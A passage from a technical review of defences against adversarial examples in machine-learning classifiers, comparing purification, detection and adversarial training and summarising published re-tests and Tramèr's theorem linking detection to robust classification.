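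Neither survey applies its distinction quite consistently to adversarial training. Akhtar and Mian first sort defences by what they modify, and use the complete/detection-only split only for methods that change the network or attach another model to it. They put what they call "brute-force" adversarial training under modified training, where the split does not apply, yet they describe Mądry and colleagues' PGD training among the complete defences. The difficulty with Miller and colleagues' distinction is that a robust classifier and a detector can work together, and a tester then has to report both sets of measurements.

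Machado and colleagues call defences "proactive" if they aim to classify an adversarial image correctly and "reactive" if they aim to detect it. These definitions match the success conditions exactly, but other researchers had already used both words differently.

Biggio and Roli call a defence reactive if it counters past attacks and proactive if it anticipates future ones. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* uses "reactive" for any defence that leaves the model unchanged. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), observes that nearly all the work on small bounded perturbations responds to a known threat, so most of it is reactive in the ordinary security sense. That survey drops the distinction between reactive and proactive defences and classifies defences by strategy.

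| Source | What makes a defence reactive | Where detection falls |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | It counters attacks that have already happened | On both sides |
| *Adversarial Examples* | It leaves the model unchanged | Reactive, beside input transformation |
| Miller and colleagues | It uses knowledge of the attack | Proactive if the detector learns without attack examples |
| Machado and colleagues | It aims to detect the altered input | Reactive |

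Machado and colleagues also classify adversarial training under gradient masking, one of several technical approaches. This describes the method poorly when it works. FGSM training can produce masking by accident, but networks trained with PGD keep much of their accuracy against attacks that use no gradients, so masking cannot be the main source of their robustness.

Defences can also be grouped by whether they change the protected model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *FAD*, call adversarial training "intrusive" because it does. Their "non-intrusive" group contains both detection and input transformation. They consider non-intrusive methods easier to move between models and say they need fewer resources, but are often much weaker. Under this grouping, purification, which cleans an input before it reaches the model, belongs with detection rather than with adversarial training.

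Recent papers often divide defences into more than two groups. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) first separates defences that come with a proof from those that do not, then divides the unproven ones into robust training, detection and purification. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) list the same three in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well AI systems can break published defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) divides defences into improved architectures, adversarial training and purification, with no category for detection. The survey preprint *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (July 2026) has eight categories, including a hybrid one.

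Most of these schemes group defences either by what they must output or by where they act. Grouping by output puts adversarial training with purification, since both should produce the right label. Grouping by position puts purification with detection, since both can be placed in front of a model without retraining it. A company that has bought a finished model will care about position, but a tester has to consider the required output, because it determines whether a refusal counts as a success.

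### Purification, the other way to eliminate

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and small perturbations consist partly of such detail. Akhtar and Mian note that heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while light compression often leaves the perturbation effective. They also cite work producing adversarial examples that remain effective after JPEG compression.

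Some purifiers go further and rebuild the image. Machado and colleagues describe image quilting, which reconstructs an image from small patches of clean training images by finding the nearest match to each part. None of the attacker's pixels remain, though the perturbation can presumably still influence which patches are selected. Another approach treats the perturbation as noise and trains a network to remove it. Wang and colleagues note that one such denoiser, HGD, needs many adversarial examples for training, a burden it shares with adversarial training.

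A generative model can learn what clean images look like without seeing any attacks. *NADD* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, lists the kinds researchers have used: generative adversarial networks, autoregressive models, energy-based models and, more recently, diffusion models. A generative adversarial network has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into an image. To purify an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives G(z) to the classifier. The generator has learned only from unperturbed images, so its closest imitation of x should leave out most of the perturbation.

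Diffusion models add noise to the input and then remove it. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, give a clear account of the method, which they apply to records of network traffic. The forward process mixes the input with random noise over t steps, after which the result is

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and āₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A neural network then reverses the steps one at a time and produces a record that looks like its training data. The noise should submerge the perturbation, so that the reverse process has no trace of it to rebuild.

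The defender has to choose how many steps to take. With the standard settings that Merzouk and colleagues used, 44 steps leave the original values at about 99% of their size and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The attacker's changes in their main test were 0.03, so the noise was five times as large. After 600 steps only about 16% of the original signal is left, and the network has to invent most of what it returns. The results follow this pattern:

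| | Clean test data | Data altered with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 86% | 2% |
| 44 steps | 80% | 78% |

Beyond 44 steps both accuracies declined, and at around 600 steps the reconstructed data was too noisy to classify correctly. The rise from 2% to 78% is impressive, but it was measured against a single-step attack that targeted only the classifier, which is the same weakness as in the flipping experiment.

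Attacking the purifier and classifier together is harder, and the difficulty can mislead both the defender and the attacker. A diffusion purifier combines two sources of gradient masking described earlier, randomness and a long chain of network evaluations. An attacker can average over several draws of the noise, and can also run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This is a fair approximation if the purified image resembles the original.

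DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, was originally reported to reach 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That would match the leading adversarially trained networks of 2023. But that paper also reports concerns that DiffPure's randomness had masked the gradients, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) cites later work in which attacks designed with knowledge of the defence lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

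*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* also ran its own adaptive attacks on web-shop pages prepared as inputs for AI agents. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy and added noise gave 39.6%. When the attacker knew which transformation to expect, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The samples were small, so the first two figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but the drops are far too large to be chance.

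Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) made adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier, at a budget of 4/255, and tested them on others. The purifiers all worked well against ordinary PGD, but examples that defeated the first one often defeated the rest. The paper also compared images before and after DiffPure and found that purification had visibly changed them without removing the adversarial effect. So a large change to the perturbation doesn't always remove its effect, and isn't always needed, since flipping the image can remove the effect while leaving the perturbation intact.

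On this record, the evidence for purification is weaker than the evidence for PGD training. An adversarially trained network is usually an ordinary network whose gradients an attacker can compute directly. Testing a diffusion purifier takes more skill and computation, so a high score is more likely to reflect a poor attack. A defender could also combine the two methods by putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, since *Keep It Real* points out that purification should work whether or not the classifier is robust.

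The same image operation can also be used for either elimination or detection. Reducing the number of colour levels is a purification step if the classifier simply labels the result. Feature squeezing, a detector that Machado and colleagues describe, instead classifies both the original and the reduced image and rejects the input if the predictions differ too much. ReabsNet checks each image with a detector and repeatedly alters any flagged image until the detector accepts it, then passes it to the classifier. Although ReabsNet contains a detector, it is an elimination defence by the definition above because its purpose is to return the right label.

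### Cases on the boundary

A network that sorts images into n classes can have an extra "adversarial" class for altered images. Machado and colleagues describe a version by Grosse and colleagues, who generated adversarial images from the training set with several attacks and labelled them all n + 1. An altered image of a cat, which adversarial training would label "cat", is labelled "adversarial" here. The attacks, the rest of the network and the way the weights change can all be the same as in adversarial training.

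Adding an extra class for adversarial examples counts as detection by its success condition, since the new output works as a refusal. Akhtar and Mian's survey lists the method only under detection, and Gong's lecture slides, *Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, list it under detection and robust classifiers under prevention. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the perturbation, so that its answer stays the same everywhere within the budget, whereas the extra class teaches it to detect the perturbation, so that its answer changes somewhere between the clean image and the altered one. Training with the extra class penalises the answer "cat" on an altered image of a cat, although the detection condition counts that answer as a success.

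Many classifiers have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer when no class has a high enough probability. Miller and colleagues criticise an attack study for not giving the classifier this option, and regard rejection as essential for authentication, such as deciding whether to let someone into a building. Admitting an intruder defeats the purpose of such a system, while turning away an employee is an inconvenience.

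Such a classifier refuses an input when it is uncertain how to classify it, and it may have no way to tell whether anyone has altered the input. It can refuse a blurred but unaltered photograph, and it will accept an altered one that it misclassifies with high confidence. This is hardly detection in the everyday sense, but it is scored the same way as a detector.

Suppose an adversarially trained network labels 700 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and 300 wrongly. The designer then adds a threshold, and the network rejects 100 of the images it had labelled correctly and 200 of those it had labelled wrongly.

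| | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| With a threshold | 600 | 300 | 100 |

The system is worse under the elimination condition, since its robust accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, but better under the detection condition, since the attacker now succeeds on 100 images instead of 300. The weights are the same in both rows, so it makes sense to still classify the training method as elimination and to classify the complete system, once it may refuse, as detection. The improvement in the second row would shrink if the attacker looked for perturbations that produce wrong answers with high confidence.

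Certified defences can belong to either the elimination or the detection family. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) divides defences into empirical and certified ones and places adversarial training among the empirical methods. A certificate indicates how strong the evidence of robustness is, but it doesn't determine what the system does when it cannot produce one, such as whether it abstains.

The smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues certifies a distance R within which the answer cannot change. A system using this method could answer when R is at least as large as the budget and refuse otherwise. With a budget of 0.5, it would answer the input in the earlier example, whose R was about 0.64. If that input's two leading classes had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, R would be about 0.26, and the system would refuse it.

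The system receives only the input, which an attacker may have altered. If that input passes the test, the smoothed prediction is the same at every point within the budget around it, including the unaltered original. So whenever the smoothed classifier would label the original correctly, the attacker can obtain only the correct label or a refusal. This is the detection condition, proved up to the small chance of error in estimating the probabilities. The system does not check whether the input has been altered, and a refusal means only that the input failed the test.

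Some images also meet the stronger condition. If the original image has a radius of at least twice the budget, every altered version the attacker is allowed to make still has a radius of at least the budget, so the attacker cannot even force a refusal. One system can therefore provide certified elimination for some inputs and certified detection for others.

Abstaining also lowers accuracy on clean data. If Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model abstained on every image without a certificate reaching an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, it would correctly label 49% of clean images instead of 67%.

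### Does "elimination" promise too much?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still fails on about a quarter of test images at the standard budget, so "elimination" can sound like an overstatement. The wider record is worse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) judged most defences that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly ineffective, and in their benchmark paper Carlini and Rando count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis defeated.

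The usual reply is that "elimination" names an aim. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Security Matters* that the defender aims to classify every input correctly, whether natural or manipulated. Akhtar and Mian require only "acceptable accuracy" from what they call a complete defence, though "complete defence" is a stronger name than "elimination". "Detection" also names an aim, since people call a system a detector even when it misses many attacks.

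This reply is sound on classification. Testers must classify a defence before they measure it, because they need to know whether to count refusals as successes. But readers who see the word "elimination" without a figure for robust accuracy are likely to assume the method does more than it does. Miller and colleagues' term, "robust classification", is more modest and describes adversarial training well. It suits purification less well, because a purifier doesn't make the classifier itself any more robust.

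## How do detection defences work, and have they held up?

A detection defence measures a quantity that tends to differ between altered and unaltered inputs, called the signal, and uses a decision rule based on it to accept or refuse each input. The rule is usually a threshold. A stricter threshold raises the share of attacks caught (the detection rate), but also the share of clean inputs refused (the false positive rate).

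### Signals and decision rules

The most direct way to detect adversarial inputs is to train a classifier to recognise them. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues proposed adding an "adversarial" class to the original network, with the system refusing any input for which that class scores highest. Zhitao Gong and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained a separate classifier to tell clean images from altered ones. Metzen and colleagues also trained a second network, but gave it the values from the classifier's intermediate layers instead of the image. In these two designs, the system refuses an input when the detector's score for "altered" passes a threshold. All three designs learn from examples of attacks, as adversarial training does.

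Other detectors apply a statistical test to the classifier's internal values. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network labels it "dog", the values inside the network may still be unusual for a dog. Feinman and colleagues compare the input's values in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class, and refuse the input if too few of the training images are close to it.

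Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, use many small tests instead. Each "fingerprint" is the average activity of a few dozen randomly chosen units in the network. For each class, they keep the fingerprints whose values differ clearly between clean images of that class and altered images that the network wrongly puts there. If F₁, F₂, … are the fingerprint values for an input with predicted class y, the detector computes

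ln[p_clean(F₁ | y) / p_attack(F₁ | y)] + ln[p_clean(F₂ | y) / p_attack(F₂ | y)] + …

and refuses the input if the total is too low.

For example, suppose a fingerprint averages 1.0 on clean dogs and 0.4 on altered images labelled "dog", with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. A value of 0.6 is about twice as likely to come from an altered image, which is weak evidence. Ten fingerprints that each give this much evidence make the observations nearly 800 times as likely under an attack. Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the fingerprints are independent within a class. Fisher and colleagues argue that they nearly are, because each one averages units from different parts of the network.

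Feature squeezing, the detector that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, comes from Xu, Evans and Qi. It can simplify the image by reducing the number of colour levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Networks usually tolerate such changes to clean images, but a carefully tuned perturbation often stops working. For example, suppose the network gives an altered image of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", which become 0.2 and 0.8 after squeezing. The absolute changes add up to 1.4. If a clean image of a cat goes from 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog" to 0.90 and 0.10, the total is only 0.1, so a threshold of 1 would separate the two images. Feinman and colleagues' second detector is similar, but it changes the network instead of the image. It classifies the input about 30 times, switching off random units each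 time, and rejects the input if the outputs vary too much.

### Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten defences from the first seven papers on detection. They considered an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, including its weights, and one who knows its type and training method but lacks the weights and the exact training data. Their attack, which is much stronger than FGSM, searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so they set no fixed budget and measured how much larger the perturbation had to be than on an undefended network.

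Two of the ten defences don't refuse any inputs. One blurs the image and the other keeps only its main components, and both then classify the result, so they are elimination defences by their success condition. Neither was more robust than an ordinary convolutional image classifier once the attacker knew about it. The table gives results for the other eight.

| Signal | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
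|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: caught 98.5%. CIFAR-10: catching 70% meant refusing 40% of clean images | Always succeeded; perturbation 10% larger on MNIST |
| Separate classifier on the image | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: as above | Always succeeded; perturbation about 10% larger on MNIST |
| Second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, refused 28% of clean images | Succeeded; perturbation 34% larger |
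| Minor components of the image | Worked on MNIST, no usable signal on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Main components of inner layers | First stage on CIFAR-10: caught 56%, refused 40% of clean images | Already ineffective |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | No difference found, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Already ineffective |
| Closeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST; perturbation 86% larger |
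| Variation when random units are off | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeeded; perturbation about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. In every case, the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals.

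Hiding a detector's weights did little to prevent attacks. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half of the training data to build a copy of the extra-class network, and the defender trained the real one on the other half. Attacks made on the copy fooled the real network 98% of the time, the same rate as without a defence, and needed perturbations only 4% larger.

Some of the original results came from testing with weak attacks. The detector on inner layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, but only 81% from the stronger attack in the table, with many false positives. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the last detector was also too weak. Although they designed it for that detector, 60% of the examples were still caught. Their second attack, better suited to the defence, succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported a fairly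 good detector.

The detector based on minor image components failed for a different reason. It relied on a property of the MNIST dataset that had little to do with adversarial examples in general. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, and the detector was picking up those changes. An attacker can leave the border alone, and photographs have no such border.

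Detection based on closeness to the training images failed on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the altered image scored as more typical of its predicted class than the original image did of its own. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that inherently separates adversarial examples from natural ones. That conclusion is well supported for the signals they tested, though ten failures can't prove that no such property exists.

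### Detectors that came with adaptive tests

By 2020, designers usually tried to attack their own defences before publishing, so detectors from that time are a harder test of whether detection works than those of 2017. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen of these later defences, five of which included or consisted of a detector.

*The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to the input and refuses it if the class scores shift unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues' strongest attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence caught none of the attacked images, even though it refused some clean ones.

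*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* combines a similar noise test with a count of how many steps an attack needs to change the input's label. The idea was that an altered image could pass one test but not both. Attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, again without being detected. A third system, a generative classifier that also refused inputs with unusual class probabilities, failed against every attack on CIFAR-10.

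One detector for altered speech recordings transcribed part of each recording and checked whether the words matched the start of the full transcript, on the assumption that an altered recording would fail this check. Tramèr and colleagues could still make the system produce any chosen transcript undetected. Evading the detector raised the typical change to the sound wave only from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536.

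The noise-based detectors seem to respond to traits of particular attack programs. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image unusually close to the boundary between two classes. Others continue until the network's confidence is unusually high. Clean images tend to lie between these extremes, but nothing prevents an attacker from producing altered images that do too.

The fifth detector used adversarial training. For each class, Yin and colleagues trained a separate network to give high scores to clean images of that class and low scores to images of other classes, even after the worst perturbation within the budget. They used these networks in two ways. In one, an ordinary classifier assigns a label and the detector for that class accepts or rejects it. In the other, the answer is the class whose detector gives the highest score, unless that score is too low.

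Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand attack because it was simple and its designers had tested it carefully. At a false positive rate of 5%, their attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second. Using more steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point, so the figures are probably close to the defence's true robust accuracy.

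Even the better version was less robust than a single network trained with PGD in the usual way. But it was the only one of the five to keep a substantial part of its robustness, which came from adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a possible weakness in how Yin and colleagues trained it. Each detector learned to reject altered images of other classes, but not to keep accepting altered images of its own class.

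Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not for being easy to break, but their results still don't give a failure rate for detectors in general. They point out that automated tests such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors. A reader can look up an adversarially trained network's robustness on RobustBench, but a detector's reported robustness often depends on who designed the attack for that one paper.

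### When attacks are rare

A detector can also be of limited use when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The detector raises 95 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

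πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| Share of inputs that are attacks | False positive rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |

When attacks are rare, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change these shares, whereas lowering the false positive rate changes them a great deal. This is a good reason to follow Carlini and Wagner's advice to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, though even 1% is far too high for rare attacks if a person has to check every alarm. The extra-class detector on CIFAR-10, which caught 70% of attacks but rejected 40% of clean images, would raise about 5,700 false alarms for each real one.

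Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and altered inputs. In such a test, if a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, 95% of its alarms are correct, but that figure is a very poor guide to how it would perform in ordinary use.

Refusing 5% of users may be acceptable for a website that only asks them for another photograph, but about 50,000 alarms per million inputs would probably be too many for analysts who have to check every one.

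### What speaks for detection

A separate detector's main practical advantage is that it can protect any pretrained model without changing it, as Fisher and colleagues note. In *TAD*, Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) attached detectors to systems that monitor computer networks for intrusions, which they point out cannot always be retrained once in use. The filters that screen requests to language models are also separate from the models they protect. The extra class lacks this advantage because adding it requires retraining the classifier.

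*A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert, 2019) adds that an operator could switch a detector on only where attacks are likely. When the detector is off, the system keeps its original accuracy and speed. Some detectors are slow, however. Feature squeezing classifies several altered copies of each input, and one version of the detector in *The Odds are Odd* needed thousands of noisy copies.

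Detection can also reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, depending on the threshold. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. If the ordinary network were instead given a detector with a 5% false positive rate, and the detector refused correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same rate, the system would still answer about 90.4% of clean images correctly. With a 1% false positive rate, it would answer about 94.2% correctly. The false positives would also be refusals rather than errors, and a refusal is often better than an error. But the accuracy advantage disappears at the 28% and 40% false positive rates in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

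Detection also gives the operator a record of attacks. When an adversarially trained network resists an attack, it returns the right label and the operator never learns that anyone tried. An alarm lets the operator block the sender or study the input. The record can be useful even with a high false positive rate, because alarms from an attacker may cluster. If a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 altered inputs sets off about 950 alarms, while an ordinary user who sends 1,000 inputs sets off about 50.

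An attacker with a private copy of the system can avoid leaving this trail. Fisher and colleagues consider a detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. The attacker tries a few thousand altered inputs on the copy and sends the real system only the few that pass. With 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. The inputs sent to the real system have already passed the same detector on the copy, so the 99.9% detection rate doesn't apply to them.

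Fisher and colleagues respond by building a large bank of fingerprints and picking some at random for each input, so the attacker can't know which ones to beat. They report near-perfect detection on ImageNet with few false alarms. The random choice stops the attacker from knowing for certain whether an input will evade detection, but it helps much less if one perturbation can fool most of the bank. They therefore try to keep the overlap between fingerprints small, and the defence depends heavily on how well that works. Two of the detectors described above, the one that switches off random units and *The Odds are Odd*, also relied on randomness, and both failed against attacks designed for them.

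### Comparing and combining detection with adversarial training

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison in particle physics in *Shapes are not enough*. They studied networks that use 30 measurements of each event to separate collisions producing a Higgs boson from background events. Their attack changes the measurements but keeps their overall distributions and correlations almost the same, so physicists' usual checks would miss it. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted label changes.

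| Defence | Fooling ratio on the Higgs data |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.70 |
| Adversarial training, average over rounds | about 0.20 |
| Adversarial training, best round | about 0.15 |
| Detector | 0.05 to 0.08 |

On these figures the detector did better, but the comparison favours it in two ways. An event no longer counted as fooling the network if the detector caught it, whereas the adversarially trained network had to keep the event's label unchanged. The adversarial training was also a weak version, because Bechtle and colleagues made all the training examples against the initial network and added them to the data in batches, instead of attacking the current network at every step as PGD training does.

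The attacks weren't adaptive either. They were mostly generated using separately trained copies of the classifier, and they weren't designed to evade the detector. This is a reasonable choice for Bechtle and colleagues, because they want to know how far errors in simulated data could mislead a network, and such errors don't adapt to a detector. But it makes the low fooling ratio weak evidence that the defence would stop a deliberate attacker.

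Bechtle and colleagues also looked at false alarms. In a second task, at strict thresholds, the detector accepted about 80% of clean events, and it did almost as well on real collisions as on the simulated ones it was trained on. When they trained it ten times, several of the resulting detectors flagged the same clean events as adversarial, more often than chance would explain. So at least some false alarms come from the events themselves, and retraining would not remove them.

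Debicha and colleagues compared one detector with several, each given a different part of the information passing through the intrusion-detection system. Several detectors worked better than one when the system processed its inputs in parallel branches, presumably because the detectors had more varied evidence. The attacker knew the intrusion-detection system but not the defence, so the test was not adaptive.

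Cennamo and colleagues combined detection with adversarial training. Their detector classifies several distorted copies of an input, joins the resulting probabilities into one list, and compares that list with the average list for the predicted class. They tested this detector and feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with and without adversarial training of the classifier. The scores below are areas under the curve, where 50 is chance and 100 means that the detector rates every altered image as more suspicious than every clean one. "CW" is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

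| Detector and data | CW, ordinary classifier | CW, with adversarial training | FGSM, ordinary classifier | FGSM, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cennamo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 67.5 | 78.4 |
| Cennamo and colleagues, traffic signs | 99.8 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 92.8 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Feature squeezing, traffic signs | 96.6 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 89.5 |

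Adversarial training mostly helped the detectors against FGSM, but on the traffic signs it made both detectors worse against the CW attack. Cennamo and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had become slightly less accurate. They had trained it on FGSM examples for only a few epochs, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the CW attack rose only from 13.3% to 14.2%. The study therefore doesn't show what a detector would add to a strongly robust network. Its attacks also targeted only the classifier, not the detectors.

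A strongly robust network might help detection. The attack that defeated *The Odds are Odd* made the classifier's scores for an altered image resemble those for a real image of another class. This is hard to do against an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues think their attack would probably fail there, though they leave open whether a better one would succeed. They also found that many defences that added a component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The extra component had made the attack used in training less effective, so the network learned from weaker examples. A designer could avoid this particular problem by training the network first and then adding the detector.

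## Is detecting a perturbed input easier than classifying it correctly?

Any system that labels every perturbed input correctly also meets the detection condition, so detection cannot be harder than correct classification when the maximum perturbation size is the same. Many researchers assumed that it was much easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes them turning to detection because correct classification had proved so difficult. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a limit on how much easier detection can be. If computing time doesn't matter, detecting perturbations up to a given size is as hard as correctly classifying perturbations up to half that size.

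Tramèr starts with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. One research team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another reports a system that can refuse inputs, with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79% at 4/255. The second claim is harder to judge, because detection has few established results to compare it with. But if the second claim is true, a classifier as good as the first team's must exist, though it may be too slow to be practical.

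### Risk with and without refusal

The robust risk of a classifier C at distance ε is one minus its robust accuracy. An input x with correct label y counts towards it if

C(x + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For a system D that may refuse, Tramèr defines the robust risk with detection. An input counts towards this risk if

D(x) ≠ y, or D(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Under this definition, refusing an unaltered input counts as an error, but refusing an altered one does not. Robust accuracy with refusal is one minus this risk.

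### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose D has robust risk β with detection at distance ε. Tramèr's main theorem shows how to build a classifier C that never refuses, has robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2, and is at least as accurate as D on clean inputs. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered, C works as follows:

1. Run D on z. If D gives a label, return it.
2. If D refuses, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and return D's label for that input.
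3. If D refuses all of them, return a random label.

Suppose D is robust on a picture of a cat with a budget of 8 levels. The attacker of C may change each colour value by at most 4 levels, which produces a picture z. C then searches within 4 levels of z for a picture that D accepts. Every candidate is within 8 levels of the original, so D either refuses it or labels it "cat", and any label that C finds is correct. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within 4 levels of z and D accepts it.

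The proof rests on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If x is the original and x′ is the input that the search finds, then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

C is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where D is robust at ε. On clean inputs, C gives the same label as D whenever D gives one, so it loses no accuracy.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit five times, so that the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, since it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only up to two, by choosing the nearer valid message. If it receives 01100, which is two flips from 00000 and three from 11111, it reads the message as 00000. If noise had flipped three bits of 00000 to give 01110, the receiver would detect the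 error but correct the message to 11111.

In C, the second step takes far too long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels either way, there are about 10²⁹³¹ candidate inputs. A program could use gradients to look for an accepted input, but with a deep network it isn't guaranteed to find one.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier C with robust risk β at ε/2, one can build a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector rejects an input if C labels any point within ε/2 of it differently, and otherwise returns C's label.

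To see why this works, suppose C labels everything within 4 levels of a cat picture "cat", and an attacker moves the picture 8 levels to a point that the detector accepts as "dog". The detector accepts that point only if C labels everything within 4 levels of it "dog". But the point halfway between the two pictures is within 4 levels of both, and C cannot label it both "cat" and "dog". The argument holds only if such a halfway point exists, as it does for the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances.

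This construction also needs an intractable search and, unlike the other one, it lowers clean accuracy. The detector refuses every clean image on which C is accurate but not robust, so its clean accuracy equals C's robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, would become a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. But out of every 1,000 clean images, the detector would refuse about 183 of the 936 that the network labels correctly.

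A certified classifier makes the converse practical because its certificate replaces the search. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model gives certified correct answers on 49% of images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If it answered only when it could certify that distance, then by the halfway-point argument no attack of up to 1.0 on those images could cause a wrong label, apart from the small chance of sampling error.

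### A plausibility check for published detectors

The theorem lets readers judge detectors against the long public record of robust classifiers. They can compare the robust accuracy that a detector's designers report with that of the best known classifier at half the perturbation budget.

Many detection papers don't report robust accuracy, but they do give a false positive rate and a false negative rate (the share of attacks missed). Tramèr combines these with the classifier's ordinary error rate:

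robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error rate.

The system can fail on an image only if it rejects the clean version, mislabels the clean version, or accepts a harmful perturbed version. Subtracting these three error rates from 100% therefore gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound tends to understate the robust accuracy the designers are claiming, because it counts some images twice. For instance, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% ordinary error, 19% false negatives and 20% false positives at an ℓ2 distance of 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

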